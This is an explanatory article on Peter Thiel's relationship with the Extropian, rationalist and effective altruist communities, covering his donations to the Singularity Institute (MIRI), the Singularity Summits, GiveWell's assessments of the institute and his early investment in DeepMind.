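# Peter Thiel and the Rationalist and Effective Altruist Communities of Silicon Valley

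## Who are the rationalists, the effective altruists and the people around Peter Thiel?

Peter Thiel is a German-American investor, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and one of the best-known conservatives in American technology. In the 2000s he became an early patron of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area formed around the institute. Thiel now counts the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He uses "the Antichrist" to mean a ruler or world state that gains total power by promising safety from catastrophe.

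The rationalist community is a movement of people who want to reason better. It grew from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members distinguish epistemic rationality (arriving at true beliefs) from instrumental rationality (acting in ways that achieve one's aims). They draw on the psychology of cognitive bias and on Bayesian inference, a method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. Many of them worry a great deal about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate but overlapping movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, and part of it works on AI risk. Thiel's circle consists of Thiel and the people, funds and projects he backs, including the venture firm Founders Fund, the Thiel Foundation and the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue projects outside college. Thiel was an early example of what commentators call the tech right, technology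 investors and founders who side with conservative or libertarian politics.

All three groups use a few of the same terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make technological change extremely fast. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement of the reasoning behind it. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of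 humanity's potential.

### The Extropians

In 1988 two graduate students in California, Max More and Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, defined it as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Extropianism was a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. Its followers discussed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), molecule-sized robots, and uploading (copying a mind into a computer).

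They were also libertarians. One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that markets and other systems organise themselves without anyone in charge. In *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's (1995) profile of the group for the London newspaper *The Observer*, More proposed turning the oceans and the air into private property, arguing that anybody can pollute a commons without paying for it. Some members had thought about building a new country out of old oil tankers. The reading list in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for a society without government, along with books on nanotechnology and robots. It also listed *The Ultimate Resource*, in which the economist Julian Simon denied that the world was running out of raw materials. The FAQ warned that enforced equality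 of outcome "leads to stagnation and stasis".

The institute was tiny, with its headquarters in an upstairs office in More's apartment. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list. The list was more important than the institute. Bostrom recalled that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly".

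The three participants who matter most here are Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. McClellan considered Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, the group's chief thinker. Hanson was promoting "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed questions so that the prices show what informed people believe. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom says he posted to the list for a few years as a student in London, and describes it as an unmoderated forum with occasional interesting ideas and much that was silly or offensive. Yudkowsky (1998), then nineteen, told the other subscribers that at ten or eleven he had read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's comic account of the early transhumanists.

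Later writers have made large claims about this list's influence. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traced rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and modern AI philosophy to it, along with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that began on blogs. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a post on the main EA discussion site, likewise credited the Extropians with much of today's online intellectual culture. In a comment on the newsletter of Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies and promotes technological progress, More wrote that Extropians had created Bitcoin and that Silicon Valley later gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. More has a stake in these claims, and nobody has established who created Bitcoin. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though, have confirmed their own connections to the Extropians. The case for Thiel is weaker, because More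 does not name him among the alumni. Thiel's ties to the Extropians are shared tastes (Rand, the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, life extension, dislike of government) and his later support for people who had been on the list.

Transhumanism did not stay libertarian either. More himself replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control and favours spreading power widely. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for people of any politics, partly to escape the cultish air critics had noticed in earlier gatherings. Pearce wanted to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and animals, an aim much closer to effective altruism than to Rand. Some people near the movement disliked its harsher views. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel retold an exchange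 in which the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted a comparison between failed reptile species and the poorest people in society. Goertzel thought that Extropianism, put that way, began to look like "a dangerous and weird fringe philosophy". The Extropy Institute's board closed it in 2006.

### The Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky came to AI as an enthusiast. In his essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled his father saying that under the present system the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to writers who predicted famine and exhausted resources.

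On 27 July 2000, when he was twenty, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), who supplied the money. Its aim was to bring about superintelligent AI sooner. Yudkowsky later recalled that his plan from 1996 to 2000 was to get any superintelligence as fast as possible, by whatever method looked likely to work. He assumed that if there was a true answer to the question of what is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would find it and act on it, so getting one sooner could only be good.

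The institute described its purpose a little differently on its tax forms. From 2000 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it gave that purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence built so that its goals are good for humanity. The two accounts are compatible because, by Yudkowsky's telling, the idea began as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that there was no moral truth for the machine to discover and somebody would have to put the right goals in.

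Yudkowsky (2001) turned the contingency plan into a research topic. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described design features that would make an AI benevolent and analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's. Human kindness evolved, and greater intelligence alone would not make a machine kind, because its goals depend on how its makers built it. A superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would therefore be dangerous even without malice, because it would be so competent at pursuing them.

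For a time, Yudkowsky believed that AI might destroy humanity but still thought attempts to restrain technology were foolish. In 2001 he dropped an earlier idea for an open-source "Manhattan Project" to build AI, but he still expected the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money, and he still thought that scientists should share everything. He also kept repeating the standard arguments against "relinquishment", the proposal by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, that humanity should give up some research in biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as too dangerous. *Live from Extro-5*, a report in the libertarian magazine *Reason* on one of the Extropians' conferences, found that nothing could have annoyed them more than this proposal.

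*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a guide by Yudkowsky and Ruby to Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays, dates the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the final break in 2003. These dates are Yudkowsky's own and retrospective, but the papers of 2000 and 2001 are consistent with them. Even after the break, he kept some of the views he was raised with. In 2008 he still thought that technology's defenders had been more or less right about the harm regulation does, and he doubted that governments could do anything sensible about Friendly AI. But he now thought his hopes for science and private industry were equally misplaced.

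The institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005. Thiel was helping it raise money by the end of that year.

### From Overcoming Bias to effective altruism

The rationalist movement grew out of an AI project partly because the project needed people. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky wrote in an April 2003 update that the institute needed bright programmers, and he mentioned plans for a book on rationality that might attract them. He wrote the material as blog posts instead. Overcoming Bias began in 2006 as a group blog written mainly by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky published several hundred essays there on probability, bias, evolution, morality and AI, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community site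 where anyone could post, and the Sequences became its founding texts.

The community grew partly through fan fiction and blogging. From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction whose hero applies the scientific method to magic. A quarter of LessWrong users surveyed in 2013 had found the site through it. Also in 2013, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), which drew many readers with no particular interest in AI. Offline, rationalists settled in Berkeley and the surrounding cities, often in shared houses.

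Effective altruism had a separate origin in moral philosophy, above all in the work of Peter Singer, who argued that distance does not lessen the duty to help people in need. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers at Oxford, founded organisations based on that idea, and the movement took its name in 2011. Its distinctive commitment is to impartiality, the view that a given amount of suffering counts the same wherever it occurs and whoever experiences it. Effective altruists fund global health, farm-animal welfare and work on risks to humanity's survival, and many choose their careers by the same reasoning.

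The dealings between GiveWell, a charity evaluator in the United States, and the Singularity Institute show how the two movements met and where they differed. GiveWell (2010) acknowledged that people at the institute thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible, and that their values overlapped strongly with its own. It called the risks and potential benefits of AI enormous, but judged that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In a recorded conversation, GiveWell (2011) observed that few of the impressive people connected with the institute explicitly endorsed it. The institute's representative answered that the two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

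In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute by then, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour. He later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Within a decade of GiveWell's first refusal, effective altruists had become a main source of money for the rationalists' founding institution.

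The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap heavily but have never been the same. A rationalist may give nothing to charity, and an effective altruist may spend a career on malaria without reading Yudkowsky. Rationalists put accurate belief first and tend to treat doing good as one of its uses, whereas effective altruists start from the duty to help and treat good reasoning as the means. Rationalist life centres on the Bay Area, while EA is also strong at Oxford and other elite universities. Many people avoid both labels and call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent", which makes any count of members unreliable.

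### Peter Thiel

Thiel was born in Frankfurt in 1967 and grew up in Ohio, southern Africa and California. He studied philosophy and then law at Stanford, where in 1987 he co-founded *The Stanford Review*, a conservative and libertarian student newspaper. In 1998, with Max Levchin and Luke Nosek, he started the company that became PayPal, and he was its chief executive when eBay bought it in 2002 for $1.5 billion. His share was about $55 million. In 2003 he incorporated Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, armies and companies. In August 2004 he became the first outside investor in Facebook, paying $500,000 for 10.2 percent of it, and in 2005 he launched Founders Fund with Nosek and Ken Howery. He supported Donald Trump in 2016, when few people as prominent in Silicon Valley did, and he was the largest backer of JD Vance's 2022 campaign for the Senate. Vance,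 who once worked at one of Thiel's investment firms, is now vice president. By October 2026 Thiel's fortune was estimated at $37.7 billion.

Several strands run through his outlook:

- He is a libertarian, and connects his dislike of regimentation with a German-language school in what is now Namibia, where pupils wore uniforms and teachers struck their hands with a ruler.
- He is a Christian who reads politics and technology through the Bible.
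- He took from René Girard, a French thinker he met at Stanford, the theory that people learn what to want by imitating one another, and that imitation makes them rivals.
- He is hostile to stagnation. His stagnation thesis is the claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970.

The first and last of these would have fit in on the Extropians' mailing list, but the Christianity would not have, because More's transhumanism explicitly excluded the supernatural. Most rationalists are also atheists.

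People on each side disagree among themselves. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, publicly debated the central rationalist fear, that one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that claimed it could improve its own tools until its costs fell so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need something on the order of the invention of brains, a standard that he thought self-improving AI could meet and Hanson did not. Effective altruists also disagree about how much of their money should go to AI.

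Thiel's circle is even looser, held together more by investment and friendship than by doctrine. Alex Karp, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and runs it, backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, the year Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention.

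## How much did Thiel give the Singularity Institute, and what did it get from him?

The Thiel Foundation has given the institute $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated on 30 April 2026. That is a small sum for Thiel but was a large one for the institute, which in its first decade had a handful of employees and less than a year's spending in the bank. The gifts with known dates run from the winter of 2005 to early 2011, and Thiel almost certainly gave more after that.

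### The first gifts

Thiel, who was then running a hedge fund, met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, not knowing who Thiel was, explained to him the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known, so investors cannot expect to beat the market. This story rests on recollection, though there are records of much of the money that followed.

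The Singularity Institute had moved to the Bay Area that February. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a LessWrong post about the institute's accounts, later guessed that it would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), the finished version of that post, reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and found a balance of only about $32,450 at the end of 2004.

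On 20 December 2005 the institute opened a fundraising drive, the Singularity Challenge, in which Thiel promised to match others' donations up to $100,000. His pledge was about three times the institute's total balance a year earlier. The drive ran until 19 February 2006 and, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, succeeded, which means it raised about $200,000, half of it from Thiel. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the drive closed.

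Donations rose markedly in 2006 and kept growing, which the LessWrong reviewer attributed to new large donors. The institute's spending on its officers also jumped that year. It had previously paid Yudkowsky through research grants, but from 2006 it reported regular salaries.

In May 2007 the institute announced a larger challenge with $400,000 in matching funds, half of it from Thiel. The reviewer found only $125,000 from Thiel for 2007 in the tax filings. A matching pledge sets only a maximum, so part of his $200,000 may have gone unclaimed or arrived in a later year. Two other people gave similar amounts in 2007, Robert Zahra Jr ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). Thiel therefore supplied 39 percent of the three donors' combined $323,000.

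Thiel and a few others provided most of the institute's revenue. The reviewer had expected it to rely on many small donations from enthusiasts, and admitted to being wrong. In the draft version, the reviewer wrote more strongly that the institute could not have provided the services it did without Thiel's initial support, and that losing any major donor would force it to cut back. Its reserves could not cover a year's spending. In 2009 it also discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

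### The Singularity Summits

Thiel also helped the institute find an audience. On 13 May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, in cooperation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting the Singularity, and Thiel, who helped pay for it. The speakers included Thiel, three people from the old Extropian circle (More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The Summit took place every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York after the first year. Thiel spoke again in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

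Admission to the Summit was free at first, and the 2007 event cost the institute $101,577. In 2008 the institute began to charge for tickets and take sponsors. The 2009 Summit brought in $194,686, nearly a third of the institute's receipts for the year, and the 2010 Summit made a profit. The Summit, which Thiel had helped to start, had thus become a second source of income, independent of his donations.

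The Summits mattered more for the people they brought together. The LessWrong reviewer argued that the Summits made an odd subject respectable and introduced the institute to future donors and researchers, but conceded that these benefits are hard to measure. The 2010 Summit had one clear consequence, which was Thiel's meeting with the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, described the second-to-last panel on the 2009 programme, which had no particular topic. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, questioned Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who wants to reverse ageing. Vassar asked when each of them had realised that he wanted to change the world. Thiel said he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned of the Singularity it was natural to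 get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he had seen there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. A few people laughed or clapped.

Vassar then asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. De Grey chose other existential risks, and Yudkowsky chose human rationality. Thiel chose competition, which he thought could be extremely good but could also go much too far and crush people. He had been a serious chess player in his youth, and said it was better for him that computers had overtaken people at the game, because it showed him that he should not strain so hard over it.

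The panel also disagreed about persuasion. De Grey wanted to embarrass people who defend ageing into seeing how wrong they were. Thiel thought this was a poor approach, because people have different values and may have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs. He said he preferred to try hard to explain himself. The writer found Yudkowsky condescending even in front of a friendly audience, and thought Thiel was easily the most charming man on the stage. If other outsiders shared this one unsympathetic observer's impression, Thiel was useful to the institute as a speaker as well as a donor, since he could present its cause to people whom Yudkowsky put off.

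In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, its own name and its web domain to Singularity University, a separate organisation that runs courses on new technology. The institute renamed itself MIRI and worked mostly on mathematical research. Some supporters approved of the narrower focus, while others worried that the Summit would lose its emphasis on the long term.

### The fundraiser of December 2010

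Thiel made his most public appeal for the institute, and for seven other non-profits, at an event called Breakthrough Philanthropy. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* quotes a report by Wade Roush of the technology news site Xconomy, who was there. About 200 wealthy guests gathered at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, where representatives of the eight groups gave talks of about five minutes each:

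- the Foresight Institute
- Humanity Plus, the new name of the World Transhumanist Association
- the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems
- the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build self-governing communities at sea
- the SENS Foundation, de Grey's organisation for research on ageing
- the Singularity Institute
- Singularity University
- the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for feats of technology

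Thiel's foundation promised to match every dollar the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each group. Roush calculated that if all 200 guests gave the full $8,000, Thiel would owe $1.6 million. The Singularity Institute could have received at most $200,000 from Thiel and another $200,000 from the guests. There is no record of how much the guests actually gave.

In his speech Thiel distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy what already works, from "intensive" ones, which take the best things in the world and make them dramatically better. He admitted that the eight groups might sound very strange to outsiders, and argued that anything nobody has done before "will be seen as weird". Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that people with unusually long time horizons, such as Thiel, could give up the satisfaction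 of quick results to try for "a really huge win".

The event showed that the Singularity Institute was one of several long shots Thiel backed, and not the one that got the most money. In September 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing associated with de Grey, more than twice the total MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation. By 2011 he had reportedly given the Seasteading Institute $1.25 million.

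### How much of the budget came from Thiel?

The best evidence of how much Thiel gave comes from the February 2011 conversation between the institute's staff and GiveWell. According to Karnofsky's notes, the staff said they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, so his share was between 36 and 50 percent. After the conversation, Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added that gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. If the staff's year was at least as good as 2009, Thiel's share was below 40 percent. Both sides treated the numbers as rough estimates.

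Thiel's contribution looks larger compared with the institute's spending. His gift equalled half of the roughly $500,000 it spent each year, and exceeded the $226,000 combined pay of its four full-time employees: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, about $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. The other workers received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. In the year to February 2011, at least, Thiel gave no more than half of all donations, though one critic on LessWrong supposed that he might be giving more than everybody else combined.

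The three gifts with a known date and size total $475,000: $100,000 from the first challenge, $125,000 in 2007 and $250,000 in the year to February 2011. That leaves $1,152,000 of the foundation's total, about 71 percent, undated. The undated amount is larger if Thiel made any of the early gifts personally rather than through the foundation.

Gifts from 2008 and 2009 are too small to account for the unexplained amount. The institute received $432,139 in gifts from all donors in 2009, and the LessWrong reviewer found that donations had grown steadily up to then. Even if Thiel had been the only donor in both years, hundreds of thousands of dollars would remain unexplained, so he almost certainly kept giving after the GiveWell interview. MIRI classes a donor as recent if they gave at least $500 in the past five years, and it classes the Thiel Foundation as a past donor. Any substantial gift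 therefore came before the spring of 2021.

The money was a small part of Thiel's philanthropy. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* show charitable disbursements of about $108 million from 2011 to 2024. The gifts MIRI credits to the foundation, including those made before 2011, equal 1.5 percent of that sum.

### What Thiel's name was worth

The staff also hoped that Thiel's name would persuade other donors, but it did not persuade Karnofsky. When they named Thiel and Tallinn as their biggest endorsers, he replied that he had already known about Thiel but not about Tallinn, and that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

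According to the staff, Tallinn spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found nobody, and then became a donor. If that is accurate, his support gave outsiders more reason to think the institute was right than Thiel's did, because Tallinn had checked the argument first and Thiel backed many improbable ventures.

Karnofsky agreed with the institute that an AI with bad goals was an existential risk, and that a Friendly AI, if somebody could build it first, would do an astronomical amount of good. But he doubted that the institute's work would help. He said the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored or disagreed with them.

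He also could not tell whether the institute had the right team. He saw no patents or commercially useful inventions, and its publications were in philosophy, which he considered of questionable relevance. He reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into achievements that others would recognise, and that trying to do so would help the institute check its own intuitions.

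The staff accepted much of this. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they said they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky had started a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, and then decided it was the wrong problem. But they resisted the demand for inventions, because the institute existed to make sure that Friendly AI came before the unfriendly kind, and useful discoveries about general AI could help the wrong project if they became public. Karnofsky answered that a group with unique insights should be able to gain money and credibility by selling something harmless, such as better speech recognition or translation.

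Supporters sometimes argued that the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation to the institute. Karnofsky rejected this argument and called it "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The institute's staff said that they did not rely on such reasoning either.

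The institute was not asking GiveWell for a recommendation. Its staff had no immediate plans for more money, though they thought an eventual project to build Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky wanted to know whether to tell existing donors to "hold" (keep giving) or "sell" (stop), terms he borrowed from stockbrokers.

Karnofsky did follow up on Tallinn. After a phone call that included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the two corresponded from 10 May to 24 June 2011, but Tallinn did not persuade him. In his May 2012 essay, Karnofsky added an objection about AI itself. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on the world to reach a goal, and a tool, which works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person, as mapping software does when it suggests a route. If people could build very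 capable tools, he argued, they might get most of the benefit of advanced AI without first solving the problem of Friendly goals.

Karnofsky also wrote in the essay that he had seen no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and that Thiel's remarks at the Summits made him suspect Thiel disagreed with them. Thiel's endorsement therefore did little to persuade Karnofsky. Karnofsky later directed far more money to the institute than Thiel ever gave it.

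### The donors who replaced him

Other donors were taking over Thiel's role before GiveWell reached a verdict. On 21 December 2010, five years after Thiel's first challenge began, the institute opened a similar challenge in which Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000. In the summer of 2012, several major donors together matched $150,000 in gifts, and MIRI reported that the drive raised $300,000 in total.

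The institute also found donors in the community that Yudkowsky's writing had created. At least four of its major donors in 2013 had first discovered the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

The largest change began in 2016 with Open Philanthropy's first grant. Open Philanthropy credited the decision to the judgement of three people, including Karnofsky, and wrote that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the following year. The next grant was seven and a half times as large, and the two-year grant of 2020 came to $3.85 million a year, more than twice the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total.

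Cryptocurrency supplied the rest of the new money. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is now MIRI's second-largest named donor. A smaller past donor, Alameda Research ($132,226), was the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's richest supporters. The totals that MIRI published in April 2026 show how far the new donors had overtaken Thiel:

| Donor | Total | Multiple of the Thiel Foundation's total |
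|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | 9.8 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | 3.3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | 2.1 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | 1.0 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | 1.0 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | 0.7 |
| EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund | $788,994 | 0.5 |
| Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer | $773,137 | 0.5 |

The comparison is inexact because MIRI's totals for recent donors include matching funds that their gifts brought in, and because a dollar was worth more in 2006 than in 2021. Tallinn's line also understates his role, since he is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

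The table leaves out anonymous donors, one of whom may be the largest. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. The list is incomplete (it omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example), but the donors whose totals are public appear from largest to smallest. An anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 is first, above Open Philanthropy. If the order holds for anonymous donors too, this person gave more than $15.9 million. Another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026, is between Buterin and Tallinn. In an older version of the page, from when MIRI had posted its tax filings only up to 2022, the Thiel Foundation ranked above Tallinn, who has since passed it by $4,447.

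Effective altruist funding has also slowed. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At most about $1.2 million of Open Philanthropy's listed total has come since then, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total has risen from nearly $900,000 to almost $3.4 million.

MIRI now handles far more money than Thiel ever gave it. In 2021, the year of its largest cryptocurrency gifts, it took in $25.6 million, according to Intellispect, a site that compiles tax data. In 2024 it took in $1.53 million and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, but it still had $16.5 million in assets. The Thiel Foundation's total gifts would cover about three months of MIRI's spending at the 2024 rate.

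## Which companies and projects came out of the shared circle?

The most important company to come out of the circle is DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Thiel's fund was its first major investor, and Yudkowsky made the introduction. OpenAI has looser ties to the same people. Members of the rationalist community founded MetaMed, a small medical research firm, with initial funding from Thiel. Thiel also funded plans to build communities at sea and paid teenagers to leave college, and a few rationalists took part in both projects.

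### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy from London, wanted to start a company to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had already given Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Few investors took the subject seriously. One prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense", according to the newsletter Blockworks.

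Thiel was a natural person to approach because he helped pay for the Singularity Summit and liked improbable ventures. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit partly to reach him. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the engineering magazine JPT, describes Hassabis walking nervously to the podium and stalling before the word "AGI" as he announced that he would talk about approaches to building it.

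*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he brought up the game before his company. He told Thiel that good players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though the two pieces have the same value. Thiel asked him to come back the next day with his co-founders.

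Writers disagree about where this conversation took place. Metz and colleagues say that Yudkowsky introduced the two men at a cktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his biography *The Infinity Machine*, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that they met at the Summit, before the visit to the house. *Book Review*, a post about the biography on the newsletter Millicosm, gives a more detailed account in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. Yudkowsky's role is therefore well attested, but the details rest on what participants remembered years later.

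The size of the investment is more certain. Metz and colleagues put it at £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Blockworks, drawing on Mallaby, dates it to December 2010 and says it bought nearly half the company. Thiel found the company through the Singularity Institute's conference, and this one investment was larger than the total his foundation has given the institute.

DeepMind's money came from Founders Fund, where Luke Nosek was keener on the deal than Thiel. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Nosek pushed it through. Nosek had championed the fund's investment in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for another founder like Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. He and the other partners disliked the idea of investing in a company in London. Hassabis recalled in a 2017 talk, quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess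 champion who landed funding* (2023), that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and considered the power of Silicon Valley "sort of mythical". Nosek offered to fly to London for the board meetings.

Jaan Tallinn, by then a donor to the Singularity Institute, also invested in DeepMind. In the online discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he called the claim in the title "moderately misleading". His fund had skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, worth roughly $6.5 million at the price Google eventually paid.

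Founders Fund grew doubtful as DeepMind asked for larger sums. The partners wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis thought AGI would transform every product, and that anyone who asked this question had failed to understand it. Nosek promised him that the fund would lead the third round, but at the last minute it declined to lead, though it still invested some money. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the objection to the price but found it bizarre that Thiel considered DeepMind too mainstream in 2012.

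DeepMind needed a richer backer, and in early 2014 it sold itself to Google for about $650 million. Its founders demanded that Google keep their technology out of military use and let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused those terms. Founders Fund's profit is hard to work out because later funding rounds had diluted its original half of the company, but even a tenth would have brought the fund about $65 million.

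### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Thiel's network also brought Musk into AI. About two years after the first investment, Hassabis met Musk at a Founders Fund conference. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the settlers there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind.

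Musk later tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis turned him down mainly because Google had the computers DeepMind needed and Musk did not. The LessWrong reviewer also doubts that Musk could have raised enough money without Thiel's support. If so, Thiel's decision to stop investing may have affected the history of AI as much as his original investment.

Musk took the loss badly. At his birthday party in July 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who looked forward to digital minds competing with human ones and called Musk a "specieist" for objecting. On 14 August the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded held its first meeting, at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended, and before the end of the year both were backing a rival laboratory. Hassabis had hoped that a single team of elite scientists would build AGI, somewhat as the Manhattan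 Project built the atomic bomb. He believed the two men had used what they heard at the meeting to double-cross him, according to the passages of Mallaby's book that the LessWrong reviewer quotes.

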